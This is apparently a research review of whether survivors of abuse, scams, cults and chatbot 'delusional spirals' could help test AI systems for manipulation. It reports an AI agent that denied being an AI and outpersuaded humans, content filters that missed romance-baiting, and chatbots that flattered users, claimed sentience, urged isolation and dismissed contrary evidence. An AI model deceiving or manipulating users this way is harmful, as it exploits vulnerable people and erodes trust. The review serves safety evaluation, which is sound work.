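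In one of the programme's preregistered tests, Frankenhuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020) asked about 200 Dutch adults to memorise and reason about relations of dominance and age between people. The researchers had predicted that people with more exposure to violence would reason better about dominance, but they did not. Those currently exposed to more violence remembered the age relations less well than other participants, but remembered the dominance relations about as well. If survivors of coercive relationships follow this pattern, they would spot familiar kinds of manipulation about as well as ordinary raters and other kinds less well, which would be little reason to hire them as testers.

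### Predicting a partner's renewed violence

Researchers have tested how well survivors of violent relationships predict whether their partner will attack again. Weisz, Tolman and Saunders (2000) compared 177 women's predictions with risk factors from earlier research and found that a woman's own prediction was the best single predictor of severe violence. Cattaneo, Bell and colleagues (2007) found that women were right about their risk more often than wrong.

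These predictions are difficult to score. A woman who expects an attack may move out or call the police, and if this prevents the attack, her prediction will count as a false alarm. Researchers may therefore underestimate how well women recognise danger.

Underestimating danger is the more worrying error. Nicolaidis and colleagues (2003) interviewed 30 women whose partners had tried to kill them, and almost half had not realised that their lives were in danger. The researchers warned doctors not to be reassured by a woman's own sense of safety. The study shows that years of close contact with a violent man can leave a woman unaware that he might kill her. Because it included only women who had suffered such an attack, it cannot show how often women who feel safe are right.

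A woman's prediction may be better than an expert's checklist mainly because she knows her partner's habits and what has happened that week. A rater has no such knowledge of a chatbot. Survivors' skill at prediction is more likely to carry over to chatbots if they can follow one chatbot through weeks of conversation with the same user and then predict what it will do next, for example when the user says she has made a new friend.

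### From a dangerous partner to a chatbot's text

Bockers and colleagues think attachment anxiety may be linked to revictimisation because people who fear rejection have more to lose by resisting someone they know. A red-teamer who plays a lonely user for several weeks might start to feel some of that pressure, but someone who only labels transcripts probably would not.

The laboratory experiments resemble a rater's work more than a real date. Researchers prompt women by asking when they feel uncomfortable, and developers also tell their raters what to look for. Gidycz and colleagues object that nobody prompts women this way on a date, which is a fair criticism if the aim is to explain assault.

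A bigger obstacle is that raters read text, while most of the differences in reaction time come from experiments with audiotapes. With written stories, VanZile-Tamsen and colleagues found no difference in discomfort, Yeater and O'Donohue found a different pattern from the tape studies, and reviewers disagree about Messman-Moore and Brown's study. Survivors may be reacting partly to a change in the man's voice, which text can't convey. Pollak's findings about faces are even further from a rater's task.

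The scenarios also differ in content from manipulation by a chatbot. *Assessment of Sexual Violence Risk Perception* (2024) notes that most of them contain clear signs of danger, and survivors are unlikely to add much where manipulation is obvious. In the German tape, Felix's hint that he and Lisa should stop seeing each other most resembles what a manipulative chatbot might say. It comes almost five minutes in, and on average the women in every group had pressed the key before then. The experiment therefore reveals little about who would have recognised that remark as manipulation.

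Most of these studies also did not select survivors as this report defines them. Researchers usually ask whether particular events happened, such as sex after threats, and classify women by their answers. Some of those women would not describe the events as assault. Hammond (2006), in *Rape Acknowledgment and Sexual Victimization*, argues that studies of revictimisation should account for this. A developer would recruit only people who have recognised what happened to them, and they might be better at recognising it elsewhere. Results averaged over everyone with a history of abuse could therefore underestimate how well these recruits would do.

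A trial with chatbot conversations should ask survivors how many people had abused or controlled them, how old they were at the time, and when they first recognised the abuse or control. It should also pair each conversation that turns manipulative with a harmless one that begins the same way. For example, two chatbots could both ask a user why she is seeing her sister so often. One then suggests that the sister is jealous of her, while the other helps her plan a visit. A survivor who becomes suspicious at the first question in both conversations has learned to be wary of the topic. Developers could make use of survivors who wait for the remark about jealousy and flag it before ordinary raters see anything wrong.

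## What scam victims learn, and what they do not

Scams are easier to study than abusive relationships because researchers usually know which messages were fraudulent. They can mix scams with genuine messages, then count how many scams people catch and how many genuine messages they wrongly reject. Many scams also take place almost entirely in text, like most chatbot conversations, so what victims learn from them may carry over to a rater's work more easily than lessons that depended on a partner's voice.

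### How a romance scam proceeds

Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, interviewed 20 people who had fallen for online romance scams. Sixteen had lost money, between £300 and £240,000, and the fake relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years. Whitty divides the scam into stages:

1. **Motivation.** The target hopes to find an ideal partner.
2. **The profile.** The fraudster presents one, usually with stolen photographs. Fake men were often widowed professionals or army officers, and fake women were often poor students or nurses.
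3. **Grooming.** The fraudster claims to live abroad, which explains why the couple can't meet, and writes every day. The target confides secrets, some of which they have never told anyone. Towards the end, the fraudster may test the target by asking for a gift.
4. **The sting.** The fraudster asks for money, either starting with a small sum or inventing a crisis, such as a car accident on the way to the airport. If the target refuses, the fraudster goes back to grooming.
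5. **Renewed victimisation.** Some victims fall for the same scam again with a new fraudster. One man had done so more than 40 times.

The fraudsters claimed emergencies, sent gifts and threatened to end the relationship. One woman started sending money after a huge box of flowers arrived with chocolates and a teddy bear. Many victims asked for proof and received fake boarding passes or official-looking letters. Most said they had dismissed a warning from a friend or relative. Whitty attributes this to people working hard to explain away facts that conflict with what they want to believe. A rater reading someone else's conversation has no such motive, so a person who missed these signs in her own romance could still notice them in a transcript.

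What victims learn can be very narrow. One man left a fraudster after two weeks, when he heard about a business trip to Nigeria and a need for money. While interviewing him, Whitty realised that another fraudster, who claimed to live in Romania, was still deceiving him. This fraudster had waited more than a year before asking for money, and the man believed the relationship was genuine.

### Telling fake profiles from genuine ones

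In *Who can spot an online romance scam?* (2019), Whitty tested whether people can recognise a scam from the profile alone. She gave 261 UK adults a definition of the scam and asked them to judge 20 profiles, ten from a list of known scammers and ten from a dating site that verifies its users. Participants got 13.5 right on average, compared with ten expected from guessing. They recognised 67% of the fake profiles and 68% of the genuine ones, giving a sensitivity (d') of about 0.9 and almost no response bias. They did much better than people typically do at detecting spoken lies (d' of 0.24), but still misjudged about one profile in three.

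Whitty then looked for characteristics that predicted a high score. The strongest predictor was how long people took. With the other characteristics held constant, people who took twice as long got about 0.6 more profiles right. The 28% who believed they had previously spotted a dating scam got 0.73 more right than the rest. People with strongly romantic beliefs did worse, and people who thought more about future consequences did better. Impulsive people also did better, although Whitty had predicted the opposite. Together, the five characteristics explained only 13% of the variance in scores.

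Suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the advantage of people who had spotted a scam, since half of the profiles were genuine. But people can spot a scam without ever having been a victim of one, for example by recognising a fake profile and closing the page. Some victims may also have said they had spotted a scam, since they eventually saw through the fraud, but Whitty did not test victimhood as a predictor.

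The answers were also unchecked self-reports. Whitty asked the question after the test, so people who had found the profiles easy to judge may have been more inclined to think they had spotted a scam before. Even at face value, the advantage is 0.28 standard deviations, slightly less than the average gain from training in lie-detection experiments.

### Knowing a scam and having lost money to one

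*Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,375 people in the US and Canada who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. About 650 had ignored the scammer and 719 had responded, of whom 307 lost money. It distinguished scams that promise a reward (including romance scams), scams that threaten, fraudulent sales, and phishing, in which someone impersonates a trusted organisation to get personal information.

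For all four kinds of scam, people who had already heard of the particular scam were less likely to respond. Knowing about it in advance reduced vulnerability by up to 86%. People who had lost money to an earlier scam were more likely than others to respond to scams that promise a reward, and the survey found no clear difference for the other kinds.

Titus and Gover report a similar result in *Personal Fraud*, from an older national survey of 1,246 Americans. Fraud attempts were less likely to succeed if the target had heard of that type of fraud or tried to investigate before responding. Both surveys relied on memory, and someone who has just lost money may be reluctant to admit having known about the scam.

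If the protection comes from knowing how a particular scheme works, survivors should be good at recognising the scheme that caught them but have little advantage with others. Ordinary raters could also learn how the scheme works without losing any money, but reading general advice may not be enough. Whitty mentions a separate finding that people who consulted government websites about online safety were more likely to fall for scams than people who did not, though some of them may have looked for advice only after being cheated.

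### Why some people fall for scams repeatedly

Scammers' records show how often people pay again, including people who would never report a fraud. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) combined databases covering 1.33 million Americans who had paid mail scammers over 20 years. Victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to fall for another scam than those in their 50s. *Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact and Importance* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2025) found that most victims of mail fraud pay more than once. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021) found that the 10,000 most frequent victims had each responded between 82 and 562 times.

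This has two possible explanations, so it is weaker evidence that people learn nothing from scams than it looks. Victims may have differed from other people before the first scam, for instance by being more trusting or entering more sweepstakes. Or the first scam may have changed them or their circumstances. Titus and Gover think both play a part, though they knew of no data that could separate the two.

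The first explanation can account for a lot of repeat victimisation by itself. Suppose everyone receives two scams, and 10% of people fall for half of the scams they receive while the other 90% fall for 2%. Even if the first scam doesn't change anyone's chance of falling for the second, 37% of those who fell for the first will fall for the second, compared with about 5% of the rest. If falling for the first scam instead halves a person's chance of falling for the second, about 19% of the victims will still fall for it, roughly four times the rate among everyone else. Victims could therefore learn a great deal and still be cheated more often than other people.

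People who have been scammed once also receive more scam attempts, because fraudsters sell each other lists of people who have paid. A victim who has become better at recognising scams may still fall for more if she receives ten times as many.

It is harder to tell whether a scam changes how victims think. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,087 American adults, 19% of whom said they had lost money to a scam in the past year. The rate was 25% among the quarter of respondents who most strongly believed the world is unfair, and 17% among the quarter who believed it least. It was 14% among people who strongly believed the world can be both fair and unfair. The researchers suggest that people who are comfortable with uncertainty examine offers more carefully, but they acknowledge that being scammed may have changed people's beliefs. If it did, some victims came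 away with a darker view of the world, which is different from learning to recognise a scam. If they already held that view, it did not protect them from being scammed.

Survivors' confidence is a poor guide to what they have learned. Titus and Gover describe a survey in which victims of an oil and gas investment fraud felt that the experience would protect them from similar frauds. Yet some fraudsters specialise in offering to recover past victims' losses.

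A better test is to show past victims and other people the same messages. Robb and Wendel (2021), in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, did this as a side analysis of a training experiment. Their 712 American participants judged 12 emails, letters and text messages, seven fake and five genuine. On average, people who had lost money to fraud mistook 0.16 fewer fakes for genuine messages and 0.13 fewer genuine messages for fakes, after controlling for age, education, general trust and other characteristics.

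Both differences slightly favour past victims, but neither is distinguishable from zero. The margins of error, about 0.7 and 0.5 messages either way, are wide enough that past victims could have a useful advantage or a real handicap. Their width also suggests that few of the participants had lost money. This is close to the comparison needed to test the proposal about survivors, but with scams instead of AI outputs, and it gives no sign that past victims are better judges or more suspicious.

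### How victims find out

Many people in the scammers' records may never have realised they were victims, and those who haven't are not survivors in the sense used here. Their repeated payments are weak evidence of what people learn after recognising a fraud.

DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*, tested the effect of telling victims that they had been scammed. They randomly assigned the addresses of known older victims of mail fraud to receive nothing, a letter from the US Postal Inspection Service, or the letter followed by five more mailings. The letter explained that the recipient had paid a scammer and might receive more scams, and it gave advice on spotting them. The campaign reduced repeat victimisation. This is encouraging for the proposal because it suggests that victims can change their behaviour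 once they know what happened. But the letter both told people they had been scammed and taught them about scams, so the trial can't show which helped.

Researchers who compare survivors with ordinary raters will have trouble identifying victims who never learned they were scammed. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?*, warn that older victims are less likely than younger ones to disclose what happened. They surveyed 934 people whose payments to scammers had been intercepted by postal inspectors. Each had sent money between 1 and 168 times in 2022 and 2023. A questionnaire alone would probably have classified some of them as never having been defrauded.

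Victims of romance scams find out in different ways. Cross (2023), in *I knew it was a scam*, studied 1,015 reports that Australians who had lost money filed with a government website. She identified five things that made people realise:

- further requests for money
- something about the messages themselves
- checks that the victim carried out
- something the offender did
- a warning from someone else

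A rater reading a transcript could see further requests for money and oddities in the messages, but the results of a check or a warning from a bank usually come from outside the conversation. A victim who noticed inconsistencies in her lover's messages has practised much the same skill that a rater needs, while one whose bank called may be equally certain that it was a scam without knowing which messages should have made her suspicious. Researchers should therefore ask survivors how they found out, and test whether those who worked it out from the messages are better raters.

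### Practice with fake scams

Robb and Wendel's experiment mainly tested whether a few minutes of practice helps people recognise scams. One group received interactive training, in which they judged three fake and three genuine messages, found out after each one whether they were right, and saw which details they should have checked. Half of this group finished the training within about four and a half minutes. A second group read the same advice without practising, a third read a warning that the US Social Security Administration already sends out, and a control group read about internet addiction. All four groups took the 12-message test about one to thirteen days later.

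| | Control | Written advice | Official warning | Interactive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 12) | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Fakes accepted as genuine (of 7) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Genuine messages rejected as fake (of 5) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Approximate d', from the group averages | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.32 |

Only the interactive training helped. It made people better at recognising fakes and more willing to trust genuine messages, and their response bias stayed close to zero. The browser game Bad News, which offers little practice with true headlines, has produced much less consistent results. The difference fits the suggestion that people need harmless examples and feedback, though emails also contain clearer evidence than headlines, such as the sender's address.

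The skill was fairly narrow. People trained on messages about Social Security also became better at judging emails that claimed to come from Amazon or the Red Cross, but they did not improve significantly on letters or text messages, probably because much of the training concerned links and email headers. The benefit also faded. People tested about three and a half days after the training got 1.1 more answers right than the control group, and those tested after about eleven and a half days got 0.56 more. In a second experiment with a four-week gap, the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

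Someone who lost her savings to a scam will probably remember it longer than a five-minute exercise, but she may remember the loss better than the wording of the messages. A developer that hires survivors should therefore also give them practice on chatbot conversations, and give ordinary raters the same practice before comparing the two groups. *ScamPilot* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate conversations with scammers for training. These conversations are more like the material a rater sees than single emails are.

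### When a language model runs the scam

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) is about romance-baiting, in which a fraudster builds a romance or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked and forced to take part. In one operation they examined closely, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they had used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None of the insiders described an operation in which AI built trust by itself, and they said that trafficked workers were still cheaper.

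The researchers then tested whether a model could do it. They told 22 volunteers they would spend a week getting to know two people over WhatsApp. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o as support. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. The agent made small typos, waited before replying and denied being an AI.

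On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers to do so, and the person persuaded 18%. Volunteers also trusted the agent more and sent it most of their messages. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two partners recommended different apps and the human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, not experienced fraudsters. But newer models would probably do better than those in the study.

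When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Some had been suspicious during the week but had accepted the agent's excuses. Gressel and colleagues attribute the volunteers' accuracy to hindsight, and compare them to scam victims who see the warning signs only after the fraud is discovered. The result also suggests why survivors might have less of an advantage as raters than in their own lives, where they may be alert when other people are not. A developer tells all its raters to look for manipulation, so the others become alert too.

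The experiment did not compare past scam victims with other volunteers, and 22 people would have been too few for that. Researchers would also struggle to justify secretly subjecting someone to a week of simulated grooming after she had lost her savings to a romance scam. They could ask past victims to read finished conversations instead.

Gressel and colleagues have already generated suitable conversations, using GPT-4.1 to produce 250 seven-day romance-baiting dialogues that they are sharing publicly. The dialogues cover first contact and trust-building but stop before any request for money. The researchers ran three widely used content filters on them. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 2% of the romance-baiting dialogues, compared with 97.6% of the dialogues from a tax scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues, but for the wrong reasons, such as classifying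 a teasing compliment as harassment. The filters examined one message at a time, and almost every message was friendly.

Someone who has lived through such a scam might recognise how quickly the intimacy grows, or why a new friend keeps mentioning how well his investments are doing. But ordinary friendships can also grow quickly, and some honest people talk about their investments. The researchers also generated 250 everyday conversations, which could serve as the harmless half of a test if someone rewrote them to match the scam conversations in warmth and length. Survivors of romance scams and ordinary raters could then read both kinds one day at a time and record when they first became suspicious.

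## Former cult members and influence that builds up over months

A romance scam can last for months, but people who join a cult often stay for years. Former members describe pressure that is hard to see in any single message. Suppose a woman skips a Sunday meeting and her group leader texts her, "We missed you yesterday." The same text from a choir director would be friendly, but she may read it as a warning if she has moved into the group's house, stopped seeing her sister, and watched the leader humiliate the last person who skipped a meeting.

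### What former members describe

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China. In 1961 he published eight criteria for such an environment, which later writers applied to cults:

- **Milieu control:** the group controls what members read and hear, and whom they talk to.
- **Mystical manipulation:** leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or divinely planned.
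- **Demand for purity:** members must live up to a standard that nobody can meet.
- **Cult of confession:** members confess their faults, and the group can use what it learns.
- **Sacred science:** the doctrine is beyond question.
- **Loading the language:** jargon and set phrases cut off further thought.
- **Doctrine over person:** if a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience must be wrong.
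- **Dispensing of existence:** the group decides whose life has value, and outsiders' lives have little.

Isolation and control of information both fall under milieu control. The demand for purity helps explain why praise alternates with blame, since a member can belong to an elite and still never be good enough. The list is less useful for explaining how commitments grow, because it describes an environment that is already fully established. A newcomer might give the group one evening a week, later all her free time, and eventually her savings.

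In *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale*, Chambers, Langone and colleagues (1994) turned descriptions like these into a questionnaire. They collected 112 statements from experts' lists of dangerous practices, theories including Lifton's, and clinical experience. Then 308 former members of 101 groups, who had belonged for almost seven years on average, rated how well each statement described their group. Factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to rate alike, produced four subscales. Each has seven statements and is scored from 7 to 35, with a midpoint of 21.

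| Subscale | Examples of what it covers | Average score | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Members give up their own goals and consult leaders about decisions | 29.3 | 0.81 |
| Exploitation | The group approves of breaking the law and threatens critics | 23.0 | 0.75 |
| Mind control | Members stay because the group deceives them, and feel part of an elite | 31.6 | 0.70 |
| Anxious dependency | Leaving means damnation, and critics are in the power of evil | 26.5 | 0.72 |

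Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers within a subscale correlate. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, it does not measure whether two raters agree, so these figures don't show that two former members of the same group would describe it the same way.

There is little evidence that the scale can tell cults from other groups. Chambers and colleagues surveyed no members of ordinary groups. They cite a master's thesis by Adams (1993), which compared former members of the Cincinnati Church of Christ, which many people describe as a cult, with former members of a mainstream Christian campus organisation. The former Church of Christ members scored much higher on all four subscales. Later researchers have also divided the abuse differently. *Psychometric properties of the Spanish version of the Group Psychological Abuse Scale*, based on 61 former members, found three factors, and *Development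 and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale*, based on 138, found one. Rodríguez-Carballeira (2015) notes that researchers have no strong consensus on what the abuse consists of.

The mind control subscale is also somewhat circular. Two of its seven statements ask whether the group used mind control or coercive persuasion, and people can only agree if they already think in those terms. Most respondents had contacted one of two organisations that provide information about cults. Their scores on this subscale were the highest of the four and varied the least. This may be because nearly all of the groups deceived and pressured their members, or because the respondents had learned the same description from the same organisations. About a dozen respondents contacted the researchers, most often to say that the questionnaire had helped them understand their experience,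 which suggests that it supplied some of the understanding it was supposed to measure.

The scale also doesn't track change over time, since each respondent gives one rating for how the group worked overall. Gasde (1997) partly addressed this by using the scale to ask 61 former members of the Church Universal and Triumphant how they had perceived the group at different points. They rated the group as having seemed non-abusive before they got involved. This fits the idea that the early stages look harmless, although the former members were recalling those first impressions after they had left.

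In the survey, 43% of respondents had held a leadership position in their group. This is promising for the proposal to use survivors as testers, because many former cult members have probably also put pressure on others, while scam victims know manipulation only as its targets.

### The dispute over former members as witnesses

Sociologists of religion have argued for decades about whether to believe people who leave cults. Many call these people apostates, though some uses of the term cover only those who turn against the group. Wilson, a leading scholar of minority religions, observed that apostates' accounts are often the only information the public gets about such movements, so apostates can form or "misform" public opinion. According to Kent and Swanson (2017), by the early 1990s Wilson was urging researchers and courts to avoid these accounts altogether because he considered them self-serving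 and embellished.

David Bromley, another sociologist, emphasised what happens after people leave. Someone who gave years to a discredited group has to explain why, and anti-cult organisations offer an explanation in which the group is to blame. Bitter Winter, a magazine sympathetic to Bromley's side, summarises his account of "apostate careers", in which some former members earn much of their income from books and lectures against the group. Former members in touch with anti-cult organisations tend to give the most negative accounts, but this could also be because the people a group treated worst have the most reason to seek help.

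In 1996, Benjamin Zablocki tested the reliability of former members' accounts by comparing 105 people who had left new religious communities with 176 who still believed and 109 members of non-religious communes. The leavers' answers were as consistent as those of either other group. This counts against the idea that leavers are unusually unreliable, but it doesn't show that their accounts are accurate, since people can repeat the same mistaken story for years.

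Kent and Swanson examined two court cases that set former members against current ones. They found that most of the former members' information was credible, while current members often lied. Two cases are a small sample, and Kent is a party to the wider dispute. Still, the result makes Wilson's blanket rule hard to defend, because a researcher who followed it in these cases would have been left with the less truthful side. Chryssides, in *Moving Out*, adds that the hostile "career apostate" is only one type of former member.

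Much of the dispute is about "brainwashing", the theory that some groups can override a person's ability to choose. Kent has applied a version of it to the Rehabilitation Project Force, a Scientology programme, arguing that confinement, maltreatment and forced confessions served to keep existing members. The sociologist Lorne Dawson objected that Kent relied too uncritically on apostates and wanted to encourage legal restrictions on minority religions. Kent replied that he had used nine types of sources, including court decisions and Scientology's own documents. The two sides also disagree about what evidence would settle the matter. The strongest popular version of the theory, in which members cannot leave without a rescuer, looks doubtful, since even in Chambers and colleagues' sample, 60% had left without formal help.

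Developers don't need to resolve this, because a chatbot can manipulate someone who is able to close the app. The more important point for them is that tests of former members' testimony mostly concern facts, such as whether a leader took someone's money. A rater instead has to judge whether a request for money was part of a manipulative pattern. Former members could report what happened honestly and accurately and still interpret too much of it, or too much of other people's behaviour, through a theory they learned afterwards.

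### When the framework finds too much

A former member who has read Lifton may recognise loaded language in a chatbot's private vocabulary, or milieu control in its remarks about the user's friends. But armies, start-ups and strict ballet schools also have jargon, long hours and high standards, and a fitness chatbot may ask for daily reports, celebrate a streak and express disappointment at a missed workout. Someone who sees a cult in all of these has a low threshold for suspicion, and Lifton's checklist makes each false alarm sound well founded. Gemini also raised false alarms when Guo and colleagues briefed it on persuasion strategies without reminding it that persuasive claims can be true.

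Researchers could separate the effect of knowing Lifton's criteria from the effect of having been in a cult by giving the criteria to some ordinary raters and not to others. They could also recruit former members who have read little about cults, though these may be hard to find through support organisations. If ordinary raters with the criteria do as well as former members, a developer could use them instead.

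### People whom a chatbot drew in

Some people have now lived through months of harmful influence by a chatbot. Journalists and researchers call these episodes "delusional spirals". The chatbot typically keeps endorsing a user's increasingly strange beliefs, for example that the user has made a historic discovery or that the chatbot is conscious. Constant flattery can bypass a person's reasoning even if no one intends to manipulate them.

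The main support group is the Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson founded in Canada in 2025. Brisson started by looking for similar stories on Reddit. He messaged about 25 people in the first week, and the ten or so who replied reported six deaths or hospitalisations (WAER, 2026). By January 2026 the group had about 200 members (WCBU, 2026). One of them, James, recognised his own spiral while reading a newspaper article about another man's. Like many former cult members, he needed someone else's description to see the pattern in his own life. By March, people had submitted 350 cases to the project, Brisson told Futurism.

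In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports from the project's website. The people affected wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Pairs of clinicians coded each report, and a third clinician settled disagreements. The clinicians identified delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Even clinicians agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions (kappa 0.52).

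The two kinds of report differed most on isolation, which appeared in about 84% of the reports by relatives and others but only 31% of the first-hand ones. Loss of insight, meaning that people no longer realise their beliefs may be mistaken, appeared in 60% and 22% respectively. The reports concern different people, and relatives may write in about more severe cases. Their form also included a direct question about isolation, which will have prompted some of the answers. But if the gap is partly real, people who have been through a spiral may be poor at noticing the pattern developers would most want them to catch. Relatives who watched it happen could be better testers and would be worth including in a trial as a separate group.

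Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people from an online community for those who have experienced spirals. One had come to see that the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity". Others attributed the episode to a midlife crisis or to having been "just wrong". People who explain the episode by what the chatbot did may have learned something they can use on another transcript, while those who explain it by something about themselves may have learned little about chatbots.

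### What the chat logs contain

Former cult members' memories are hard to check because few groups record what their leaders tell people in private, but chatbots leave a complete written record. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 users, many of them through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattery. The longest log has more than 121,000 messages over 583 days.

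The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots do. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled every message, given only that message and the three before it. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who are already attached to a chatbot are probably more likely both to declare love and to keep talking.

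The percentages may be too high. The researchers checked 560 of the labels by hand, half of them for randomly chosen messages. In the random half, Gemini applied a code 49 times, and the majority of human raters applied one 25 times. Overall, Gemini agreed moderately with the human majority (kappa 0.566), slightly less than the humans agreed with each other (0.613). The researchers also had no long, harmless conversations for comparison, so they can't tell how much of this behaviour is specific to spirals.

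The logs partly match what former cult members describe.

- **Isolation:** *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a case in which a chatbot advised a man to cut all his social ties, and another in which it encouraged a user to cut off helpers.
- **Control of information:** one user in Moore and colleagues' study showed the chatbot articles and accounts from friends that contradicted its claims. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress.
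- **Rising commitments:** users went from asking for career advice to planning a wedding with a character the chatbot played, or from discussing physics to notifying space agencies of a discovery.
- **Praise and blame:** the chatbots praised users constantly, but none of the 28 codes covers blaming or shaming them.

The last difference could mislead a former cult member who has learned to watch for warmth followed by punishment, because they might wait for a punishment that never comes. People who have been through a spiral know that praise alone can be enough to manipulate someone.

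Fact-checking would not catch all of this gradual influence either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a flattering chatbot can draw even a perfectly rational user into a delusional spiral. In the model, restricting the chatbot to facts makes these spirals less common but does not eliminate them.

### Supplying the evidence without doing the testing

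Researchers already use these logs to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users' logs. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages, let it write the next reply, and had GPT-5.1 check the reply for one of 16 behaviours. Models endorsed or encouraged delusions less than the original chatbots had, though part of the drop was inevitable because the researchers had picked out the worst stretches. When GPT-4o answered again, its rate fell from 86% to 50%. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, had a rate of 16%.

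When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a test with a simulated user, described by 404 Media, the safer models instead grew more cautious as the conversation went on. The real logs may be harder for a model because they are full of replies in which an earlier chatbot had already gone along with the user. But the replay method cannot show whether a better reply would have ended the spiral, because the user's next message always comes from the old log.

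In all this work, the people who lived through the spirals supplied logs, reports or interviews, and researchers and language models judged the results. In *DelusionEval*, researchers chose the conversations and an LLM judge scored the replies. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) turns reported cases into simulated users. No published study seems to have employed people from the Human Line Project, or anyone else who has been through a spiral, as raters or red-teamers. Hamilton Morrin, the psychiatrist who led the study of the 185 reports, said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* (2025) that people with lived experience of severe mental illness still seemed to be missing from OpenAI's safety work. Yang and colleagues also recommend safeguards informed by lived experience.

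Human Line members did something close to rating on their own in the group's early days, when they spent a lot of time studying chatbot transcripts, WAER reports. The group now concentrates on peer support. Moderators and members say they have helped several people who were close to a breakdown avoid one. If so, they can recognise when someone else is spiralling, but the people who contact a support group are not a fair sample for measuring how often members would raise false alarms.

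Bromley's objection applies here too. The Human Line Project campaigns as well as supporting people, Brisson is a co-author of the study of its 185 reports, and at least one moderator is suing OpenAI. But researchers can use chat logs to check how far a group has shaped its members' accounts. They could ask former users to describe from memory when and how the chatbot's behaviour changed, then compare each account with the log. The same former users could then read strangers' long conversations, both harmful and harmless, and mark where they would have warned the user. Raters who see only four messages at a time could not do this, and nobody can read 121,000 messages for every test. Researchers would therefore have to choose excerpts from across the months without revealing how the conversation ended.

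## How raters' backgrounds change their labels

Researchers who study hate speech, gang violence and mental health have hired raters with personal or professional knowledge of a harm, and some have compared these raters' labels with other people's. The labels often differ, but most of these studies have no ground truth, so it is hard to tell whose labels are right.

### Raters from the group under attack

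The best-known comparison involving a chatbot is *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, January 2024), a Google DeepMind study in which 225 people tried to make one break its content rules. Some had to get it to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both, such as Asian men. Other participants then read the dialogues and judged on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule. These raters usually belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers deliberately gave some dialogues to people outside it.

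Members of the targeted group said that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders said so in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The paper's text gives 45% against 30% for the two rules combined, but the 30% doesn't match its own table.)

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, treat this result as evidence that lived experience brings expertise, but the percentages alone don't show that. Only 17% of the dialogues had raters from both groups, so the groups mostly judged different conversations. There was also no ground truth, so a higher rate of flagging could reflect a lower threshold. The gap was smaller for stereotypes, which is odd if expertise explains it, because knowing what people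 say about your group should help a lot there.

The raters' written reasons are more informative. In the sample the researchers read, insiders more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's hateful remark. The two groups seem to have been looking for partly different things, because if insiders had only been more suspicious, they should have flagged those unchallenged remarks at least as often as outsiders did.

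Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether members of the targeted group are better than outsiders at provoking such output. Each group carried out half of the attacks, and their success rates did not differ significantly.

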